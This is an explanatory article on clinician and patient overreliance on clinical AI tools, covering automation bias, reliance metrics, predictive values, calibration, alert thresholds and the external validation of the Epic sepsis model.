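# Overreliance on clinical AI: what clinicians and patients need to know about model limits

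## Clinical AI tools, overreliance and calibrated trust

Clinical AI tools are programs that estimate a patient's risk, interpret medical images or answer medical questions in text. Their output is usually advice that a doctor, nurse or patient reads before deciding what to do. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, its value depends a good deal on how people respond to it. A person overrelies on a tool when they follow wrong output even though their own judgement or other evidence would have served them better. They underrely on it when they reject or ignore correct output and their own judgement is wrong. Both can harm patients. A doctor who had spotted a cancer may drop the diagnosis because the software found nothing, and a doctor who had missed one may dismiss the software's correct warning.

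### Kinds of tool

Risk scores turn facts already in a patient's record into a number. The sepsis alert is a common hospital example (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection). Software calculates a score from the patient's temperature, heart rate and blood results as they arrive, and automatically warns the nurse once the score passes a threshold. While the score stays low, the nurse may see nothing.

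Image-reading AI tools take a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide and return a label, a marked area or a measurement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied one for pathology. Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a patch of stained tissue, and the software offers its own estimate for the same patch.

The newest kind of tool uses large language models (LLMs), which produce text. A physician might ask OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information, which drug suits a patient with failing kidneys. Members of the public use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in a similar way, for instance by pasting in a blood test result. The user decides what to ask and which details to include, so two people with the same illness can get different advice.

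### Who uses them

Most US physicians now use some AI at work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians named at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% is higher because it covers "any awareness or use", which includes another 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered.

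Much of this use is reading and paperwork. The most common use is summarising research and standards of care, reported by 39% of physicians, while 30% draft discharge instructions, care plans or notes with AI and 17% use it to assist diagnosis. The survey report has no current figure for risk scores, but 41% of physicians who considered risk prediction relevant to their practice either used it already or expected to within the year. Self-reports may undercount use of risk prediction tools, because doctors may not think of an alert inside the record software as AI.

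*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that more than half of physicians in a November survey said they use AI daily. Doximity, which makes AI tools for physicians, ran the survey.

Usage logs are firmer evidence than either survey, at least for a single product. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians sent 270 million queries over that period. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, chiefly treatment and management, and diagnosis accounted for 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably less able to notice a wrong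 answer. The study did not examine patient outcomes.

In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% ever consult chatbots about health for at least one of eight reasons. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

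Other surveys give somewhat different totals, partly because their questions differ. In a March poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 32% of respondents reported use in the past year. In a second KFF (2026) poll, in May, 29% reported use at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. West Health (2026), working with the pollster Gallup, found use among one in four adults in late 2025.

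Of the people in the March poll who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider. The rest may not have needed a doctor, or may have relied on the chatbot's answer; the poll does not show which. Doctors often do not know that a patient has used a chatbot. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so.

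### Trust is an attitude, reliance an action

People can use a tool often without thinking highly of it. Healthcare Dive reported on an April 2026 Pew survey in which more than 20% of respondents used chatbots for health questions at least sometimes, but only 18% rated the chatbots extremely or very accurate. People consult them because they are quick and easy to understand.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates trust from reliance, using definitions from older research on automation. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will help when a person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is observable behaviour, what the person does with the advice. Either can occur without the other. A nurse who thinks most sepsis alerts are false alarms may still examine every flagged patient because hospital rules require it. A radiologist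 who trusts the software in general may overrule it on one scan because the patient moved.

Trust questionnaires are a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

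Schemmer and colleagues found a similar gap when 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's advice, while the other also saw which words had influenced it. The second group switched from a wrong answer to a right one more often (39% of the time against 30%), but average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

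Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the tool is on the case at hand, so more trust is not always better. A dermatologist with calibrated trust would rely on an image reader for the kinds of mole it reads well and give it less weight for a kind that was rare in its training data. In the March KFF poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not. Those figures do not show which group judged AI's reliability more accurately.

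Calibrated trust is easy to confuse with model calibration, which is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of an event, about 30 of them will have it. Model calibration is a property of the software, and users can still trust a well-calibrated model far too much or far too little.

### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it.

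| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The decision is right | Underreliance, if the user's own answer is wrong |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance, if the user's own judgement or other evidence was better | The decision is right, if the user's own answer is right |

A clinician's final decision does not, on its own, show whether the AI's advice affected it. Suppose a doctor mistakenly judges a scan to be normal, and an AI tool then makes the same mistake. The doctor accepts the wrong advice, but would have made the same error without it.

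Researchers handle this by recording the user's answer before and after showing the advice. With two possible answers at each step, there are eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers label these combinations differently. One common scheme looks only at the advice and the final answer, so it counts the mistake the doctor shared with the AI as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude all four combinations in which the user and the AI agree at the start, arguing that nobody can tell whose judgement the user then followed.

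Excluding cases where the doctor and the software agree makes measurement cleaner, but it misses clinically important effects of that agreement. An unsure doctor, for example, might have ordered another test if the software had not agreed.

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used lay people or online workers, so their results may not carry over to clinicians. Thirteen of the 22 reported a measure of overreliance, but only eight reported one of underreliance, so accepting bad advice could look like the more common fault simply because more researchers have looked for it.

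### Automation bias

The most studied reason people follow wrong advice is automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. It leads to two types of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a doctor starts treatment for sepsis after a false alert, although the examination suggests something else. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no advice or alert. For example, nobody checks on a patient who is getting worse. Omission errors are harder to guard against because there is no output to disagree with.

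The idea comes from aviation, where automation had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots once did themselves. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka asked whether crews would stop checking their instruments. In a simulated flight study that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, people with an imperfect monitoring aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people who had only the gauges. Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though the gauges were correct.

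The same problem entered medicine through breast screening. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial computer-aided detection system for mammography, which marks suspicious spots on a breast X-ray for the radiologist to check. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested what happened when such software failed to mark a cancer. Readers who had its output found fewer of those cancers than readers who saw the same films without it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

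Automation bias is a tendency that researchers estimate by counting the individual cases in which a person overrelies on a tool. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour percentages alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. They counted how often wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct estimate and found a rate of 7%.

### Two rates that measure appropriate reliance

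A figure like 7% measures only one direction of error. Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates, one for each way the user and the AI can disagree.

The first, relative AI reliance, concerns cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the user switched to the right answer:

*relative AI reliance = (user first wrong, AI right, final answer right) ÷ (user first wrong, AI right)*

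The second, relative self-reliance, concerns cases in which the user was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the user kept the right answer:

*relative self-reliance = (user first right, AI wrong, final answer right) ÷ (user first right, AI wrong)*

A low first rate indicates underreliance, and a low second rate indicates overreliance. Someone who always knew which advice to take would score 100% on both, though Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to do so in practice.

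In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a user working alone is right on 70, and the AI is right on 80. On the 30 cases that the user first gets wrong, the AI is right on 24, and the user switches to its answer on 18 of those. Relative AI reliance is therefore 18 ÷ 24, or 75%. On the 70 cases that the user first gets right, the AI is wrong on 14, and the user keeps the right answer on seven of those. Relative self-reliance is therefore 7 ÷ 14, or 50%. If the user never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, final accuracy is 81%, because the user starts with 70 right answers, gains 18 and loses seven.

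The same 100 cases come out quite differently for people who handle the advice in other ways.

| How the user treats the advice | Switches to the right answer (of 24) | Keeps the right answer (of 14) | Final right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects it | 0 | 14 | 70 |
| Always accepts it | 24 | 0 | 80 |
| As in the example | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| As in the example, but holds firm more often | 18 | 12 | 86 |
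| As in the example, but takes all the right advice | 24 | 7 | 87 |
| Always knows which advice to take | 24 | 14 | 94 |

The user in the example gets 81 cases right, only one more than if they had accepted all the advice. Resisting wrong advice in 12 of the 14 cases instead of seven would raise the score to 86, and accepting the six pieces of right advice they rejected would raise it to 87. In this example, underreliance causes nearly as many errors as overreliance (six against seven), even though the user accepts right advice 75% of the time and resists wrong advice only 50% of the time. These rates have different denominators, so how much each one matters depends on the number of cases it covers.

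How serious a published figure sounds also depends on its denominator. The user in the example loses seven right answers to bad advice, which is a tolerable-sounding 7% of all cases but 50% of the cases in which the AI could have misled the user.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the user and the AI together do better than either alone. The user in the example meets that standard, with 81 against 80, despite abandoning half of the correct answers that the AI disputed. The standard is low for a hospital, and it counts all errors equally, even though a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

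The two rates need to be read together, as the hotel-review experiment shows. People who got plain advice kept 72% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but switched in only 30% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. However, people changed their minds at about the same rate whether the advice was good (30%) or bad (28%), which looks more like a general reluctance to switch than discernment. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. The researchers had deliberately picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

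Both rates assume a right answer and a wrong one, and many clinical tools return a number. For those, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the tool:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

If a family doctor puts a patient's cancer risk at 10%, the tool gives 30%, and the doctor settles on 20%, the weight is 0.5 because the doctor moved half of the way to the tool's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 from general research on advice, and 0.54 from a study of family doctors who assessed cancer risk with AI. The measure does not show whether the doctors' estimates became more accurate.

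How well anyone could do on the two rates depends on the kind of mistakes the tool makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a user could detect, from systematic errors, which do. If all 20 of the AI's errors in the worked example were random, they argue, the user should simply accept everything and settle for 80 correct answers. This argument underlies the case for deferring to the model, but it seems too strong. A doctor with good grounds for being nearly certain of a diagnosis has reason to keep it even when a tool with random errors gives a different answer. Systematic errors leave more room for improvement. If an image-reading tool fails mostly on scans from one type of machine, a radiologist who knows this can discount its advice on those scans and accept it on the others.

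## What a risk score or an alert says about one patient

A nurse can't tell from the software's accuracy figures alone how likely it is that a patient with a sepsis alert has sepsis. That also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients the software monitors. Most alerts from the same software can be correct in one part of a hospital but false in another where sepsis is rarer.

### Why the same alert means different things in different places

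Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom an alert flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag. Prevalence is the share of the group that has the condition.

Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of the patients on a general ward have sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have sepsis, and the alert flags 16 of them. It also flags 10% of the 980 patients without sepsis, which is 98 people. The nurses therefore see 114 alerts, and 14% of them are correct. Among 1,000 patients in an intensive care unit where 20% have sepsis, the same alert would flag 160 of the 200 patients with sepsis and 80 of the 800 without it, so 67% of the alerts would be correct.

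| Per 1,000 patients | General ward (2% have sepsis) | Intensive care (20% have sepsis) |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 160 |
| False alerts | 98 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 40 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 882 | 720 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 67% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.5% | 94.7% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the positive predictive value directly:

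*positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]*

The formula divides the true alerts by all the alerts. On the general ward, that is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%.

The same rule is shorter when written with odds. A 2% risk is odds of 1 to 49. An alert multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. The new odds are 8 to 49, which is again 14%. The likelihood ratio is also 8 in intensive care, so the difference between 14% and 67% comes from the patients' risk before the alert.

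Rapid tests for Covid-19 showed how large that difference can be. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Only 2% of positive results were right when five people in 10,000 had the virus, compared with about 82% when 1,000 in 10,000 had it.

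The absence of an alert is less reassuring where the disease is more common. On the general ward, four of the 886 unflagged patients have sepsis, or about one in 220. In intensive care, 40 of the 760 unflagged patients have it, or one in 19. An intensive care patient with no alert is still more than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient on the general ward. A nurse who works in both units and responds to the absence of an alert the same way in each will make far more omission errors in intensive care.

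Software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans shows the same pattern. According to *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, 40% to 50% of its alerts are false among unselected emergency patients. Its negative predictive value is above 98% in typical emergency departments, but the review's lower bound across all the prevalences it considers is only 94%.

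Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the software classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a condition is rare. The alert in the example classifies 898 of the 1,000 patients on the general ward correctly. A program that never raised an alert would classify 980 correctly but miss every patient with sepsis. *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of obstructive sleep apnea* gives the same warning, and notes that overall accuracy was still the most common measure in the studies it reviewed.

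### Discrimination and model calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients who have an event, such as sepsis, than to patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that rank every such pair correctly give an AUC of 1.

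In an example with five patients, the two who developed sepsis had predicted risks of 12% and 4%, and the three who did not had risks of 8%, 3% and 2%. Pairing each patient who developed sepsis with each who did not gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly and gets only the pair with 4% and 8% wrong, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

Doubling every risk gives the two patients with sepsis 24% and 8%, and the others 16%, 6% and 4%. The order has not changed, so the model still ranks five of the six pairs correctly and the AUC is still 0.83.

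Doubling the risk scores does not preserve their calibration. If the original scores were well calibrated, about 40 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 4% would develop sepsis. After the doubling, those patients have a score of 8%, but still only about 40 of them develop sepsis. A doctor who took the new scores at face value would think every patient's risk was twice as high as it really was.

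Researchers check calibration by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and comparing each group's predicted risk with the share who had the event. They also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened. Lower scores are better. A 30% prediction scores 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.09 if it does not. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI for gynaecological cancers, argues that a model with an AUC of 0.95 can still be dangerous if its calibration is poor. In endometrial cancer, a model that overestimates the risk of spread to the lymph nodes could lead surgeons to remove nodes unnecessarily.

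A model can also predict the overall rate correctly but fail to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. One that gave every patient on the general ward a risk of 2% would match the ward's overall rate perfectly, but it would have an AUC of 0.5 and could not help a nurse decide whom to see first.

A clinician cannot tell from a high AUC how many alerts will be right. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Extracellular Vesicle Platforms for Diagnosis and Treatment*, a review of tools for kidney disease, found that most of the models it covered had an AUC but no chosen cut-off and no predictive values for the patients who would use them. In interviews for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, some clinicians asked for sensitivity and specificity at a stated cut-off. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 was still not good if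 the balance between the two was wrong for the question at hand.

### What a threshold trades off

The threshold is the risk at which the software raises an alert. Lowering it finds more patients who have the condition but also flags more who do not. On the general ward, the same hypothetical model might perform like this at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts per 1,000 | False alerts per 1,000 | Alerts that are right |
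|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 8% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| High | 60% | 97% | 12 | 29 | 29% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one finds two more patients with sepsis but adds 98 false alerts, or 49 for each extra patient found. That may well be worthwhile if the nurse responds to an alert only by taking another blood sample, but it almost certainly is not if the next step is an operation. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* says that in eye disease, a tool that monitors patients can favour sensitivity, while one that recommends surgery needs a much higher positive predictive value.

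There is a simple formula for the threshold if someone is willing to put a value on the two errors:

*threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)*

If missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, the threshold should be 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The formula works only with well-calibrated risks. If the predicted risks are double the real ones, as described above, a 10% threshold would flag patients whose real risk was 5%.

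Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a value judgement, and the people it affects often have little say. The developer usually supplies a default, which a hospital may be able to change. The patient and the nurse who answers the alerts may never learn that anyone chose the threshold. Two patients with the same risk could reasonably want different thresholds, for instance if one dreads a missed cancer and the other dreads another biopsy.

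*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports sensitivities from 55% to 100% and specificities from 2.2% to 97.6% for products that Japan's regulator had approved. At a specificity of 2.2%, software flags about 98 of every 100 people who do not have the condition. The underlying studies had different designs, so the figures can't be used to rank the products, but they show that approval doesn't imply any particular balance between missed cases and false alarms.

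### What "30% risk" can mean for one person

Suppose a model gives a woman a 30% risk of a heart attack within ten years. If the model is well calibrated for people like her, about 30 in 100 of them will have a heart attack in that time, but a clinician cannot tell from the score whether she will be one of them or how severe her heart attack would be. Her outcome alone cannot prove the prediction right or wrong, because testing it requires results from many patients.

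Two well-calibrated models can give her different risks. A model that uses only age and sex might place her in a group where 10 in 100 people have a heart attack. Another that also uses smoking and cholesterol might place her in a group where 30 in 100 do. Both can be correct because they describe different groups. The more detailed model is usually more useful for her, although it too leaves out anything missing from her record. If the model does not use family history, and her doctor knows that her father and brother both died young of heart disease, the doctor has good reason to think her risk is above 30%.

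A predicted risk also depends on the treatment that past patients received. Suppose a hospital has always sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and few of them have died. A model trained on the hospital's records may give such patients a low risk of death. A doctor who relied on the low score to send one of them home would be making a serious mistake, because intensive care had kept the risk low.

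An alert gives less information than the score behind it. The 14% on the general ward is an average over everyone the software flags. A patient just over the threshold probably has a lower risk than that, and one far above it has a higher risk, but a nurse who sees only the alert cannot tell the two apart.

### How well clinicians and patients handle the numbers

Clinicians tend to think disease is much more likely than it is. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them residents (doctors still in specialist training) (*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 2021). Participants read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives their median estimates, followed in brackets by the range the researchers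 drew from published evidence.

| Case and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

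These errors would have affected patients. The urinary case was a man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. After a positive culture, 71% of participants would have given him antibiotics.

Most of the error came from the participants' starting estimates. Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each participant's estimates, and for a positive urine culture the median was 9, which matches the evidence. The participants revised their estimates by the right amount but started far too high. After a negative mammogram, however, the median participant did not lower the estimate at all, although the result should have lowered it.

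A panel of experts set the "true" ranges, and a doctor might dispute some of them, such as the one for pneumonia. Respondents also answered a question that required only arithmetic. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity, how likely is it that someone with a positive result has the disease? Among 1,000 people, the test would give one true positive and about 50 false positives, so the answer is about 2%. The median response was 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports that 414 family physicians in Istanbul also overestimated the probability of disease in all six cases, so the problem is not limited to doctors trained in the United States.

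Gaps in basic statistics explain part of this. *Medicine Residents' Understanding of the Biostatistics and Results in the Medical Literature* (Windish, Huot and Green, 2007) reports the results of a 20-question multiple-choice test given to 277 residents in 11 programmes in Connecticut. The average score was 41%. Only 57% could identify the more specific of two tests, and 12% could interpret a confidence interval. Residents who had left medical school longer ago scored lower, and three quarters of all the residents said they did not understand all the statistics they met in journals. Most of the questions were about reading research papers, which is a different task from judging a patient's risk.

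Results were little better nearly 20 years later, when Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems like the ones above to 30 German physicians and 56 psychology and medical students. Each problem included the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. Participants were often confident in their wrong answers. Specialists and senior doctors did better than residents, but that comparison was between only 19 people and 11. On the four open questions, an answer had to match the calculated value apart from rounding, so if the answer was 14%, a guess of 20% was marked wrong just as a guess of 95% was.

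Clinical experience does not reliably help doctors interpret diagnostic information. In the systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, two studies found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors, and one found that newly qualified doctors were more often accurate than experienced ones (29% against 15%). Research experience did improve estimates in two studies.

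Patients can also mistake a test's sensitivity for the chance that a positive result is right, even for familiar conditions such as strep throat, according to earlier work cited in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own experiment, 46 people recruited online decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI tool. One version of the tool had been trained on data with too many dengue cases. With that version, participants gave even less weight to how rare dengue is and were worse at judging when to rely on the advice. The version trained on balanced data helped participants improve at both over time. The sample was small, but the results suggest that an AI tool can give its users a false impression of how common a disease is.

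### What happens when the figures belong to an AI tool

Most of this research concerns ordinary medical tests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that studies of clinicians and AI have mainly examined whether clinicians accept the tools, and seldom whether they can interpret the performance figures.

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) showed 372 Danish GPs six written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The GPs estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated it again. For half of the study, the result came from a urine dipstick, a test GPs use all the time. For the rest, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory culture from the patient's history. Huang and colleagues told the GPs that both had 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, so the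 same result from either deserved the same weight.

The GPs changed their estimates by 18 percentage points on average after a dipstick result, and by 41% less after an AI result. About a third of the GPs largely ignored the AI. This looks like underreliance, although a real doctor might have good reason to doubt a manufacturer's figure.

More surprisingly, the GPs gave too little weight to negative results from the AI tool. With these figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third, so a negative result is more informative. For a patient who has a 50% chance of infection before the test, the correct estimate is 67% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one. The GPs interpreted the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI tool, their average response would raise that patient's estimate to about 65% after a positive result, which is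 close to correct, but lower it only to about 35% after a negative one.

GPs were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Huang and colleagues think training explains the difference. Danish doctors learn a rule of thumb that a negative dipstick of this kind helps rule out infection, but they had no such rule for the AI tool, and being told its sensitivity and specificity did not give them one. General distrust of AI does not explain the difference well, because even the GPs who did use the tool, and who responded as strongly to its positive results as others did to a positive dipstick, gave its negative results too little weight. The GPs were responding to written cases, so the effect on real prescribing is uncertain.

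The GPs also counted the same evidence twice. In later cases they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some saw a reminder on every screen that the AI had already used the dipstick, which made the separate dipstick result largely redundant, but they changed their estimates just as much as GPs who believed the two results were independent. In matched low-risk cases, antibiotic prescriptions almost doubled when a positive dipstick appeared next to a positive AI result that already included it. A nurse who treats a patient's fever as confirmation of a sepsis alert makes the same mistake, because the fever is part of the reason the score went up.

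### Natural frequencies

The best-tested way to improve these judgements is to present the numbers as natural frequencies, which are counts that keep the prevalence visible, like the counts of 1,000 patients at the start of this section. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* uses the example of a mammogram with 90% sensitivity and a 9% false positive rate, in women of whom 1% have breast cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and nine of them test positive, as do 89 of the 990 women without cancer. These counts make it fairly easy to see that nine of the 98 women who test positive, or about 9%, have cancer. "Nine in 100 healthy women test positive" is also a count, but not a natural frequency, because it leaves out how many women are healthy.

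Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, asked 48 German physicians for the positive predictive values of four tests. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and 46% when they saw natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* gives the results for one of the four, a screening test for bowel cancer with a positive predictive value of about 5%. The 24 physicians who saw probabilities gave answers from 1% to 99%, while 16 of the 24 who saw natural frequencies got it right.

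Teaching people to do the conversion themselves can work even better. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant, and 87% could after training in natural frequencies. This compares the same doctors before and after a lesson, so it measures the effect of the teaching as well as the format.

Averages across many studies are more modest. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 results from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help, though their advantage shrank when both versions of a problem came with pictures. In their finished analysis, published a year later, the average success rate was 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, so about three in four people still got the wrong answer with the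 better format. The benefit also depends on how comfortable a person is with numbers, as Hefter and colleagues point out, so the patients who most need help may gain the least.

These experiments gave people the separate numbers and asked them to calculate the answer. A hospital that uses an AI alert can do the calculation for its nurses and tell them that, of every 114 patients the software flags on the general ward, 16 have sepsis. To do this, the hospital first has to count the sepsis cases on that ward, and it needs a different figure for the intensive care unit.

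## Where a model's measured accuracy stops applying

An alert's sensitivity and specificity can change with the hospital, the patients, the equipment and the year, although the calculations for the general ward and intensive care assumed that both stayed the same. A hospital may therefore find that these figures, as well as its sepsis prevalence, differ from the published ones. The best-documented example is a sepsis alert used across the United States.

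### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic built the model on data from three health care organisations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

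In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It added little to what doctors were already doing. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

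Other hospitals had similar results. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of this first version and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Some of Epic's other tools held up better. Its deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had a pooled AUC of 0.79 against Epic's own 0.80, while its end-of-life index had 0.76 against Epic's 0.89. A clinician could not have predicted from Epic's figures alone which tools would be as accurate at other hospitals.

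### Predictions that draw on what clinicians already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and often starts antibiotics. Those orders go into the patient's record, and the first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. The score can therefore rise because the doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the model's input data contains information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

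In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how late predictions affect a sepsis model's score. They scored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time discarding more of its late predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases found | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
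| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a flagged patient in the bottom row was no more likely to have sepsis than anyone else in the hospital. The model has fewer test results to work with early in a stay, which may explain part of the fall. But late predictions were common, since in 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a test or treatment for it before the patient met the formal criteria.

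Epic said other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. That is compatible with Kamran's result, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion could still prompt a colleague who had not noticed the order to act sooner. But such an alert is not an early warning or an independent second opinion. Nurses can check whether this happens on their own ward by comparing alert times with order times. If most alerts arrive after someone has sent a blood culture, the model is mostly flagging patients whom staff already suspected of having an infection.

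### A target that stands in for the real one

Developers can train a model only on outcomes they can extract from records, and these may differ from the outcomes clinicians care about. A researcher on the 2021 Michigan test said Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He thought this explained much of the gap between Epic's figures and his own.

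Epic developed the second version of the model using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers use orders for cultures and antibiotics to determine when clinicians suspected an infection. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed are therefore counted as not having had it, and the model is scored as correct for not alerting, even though these patients most needed an alert.

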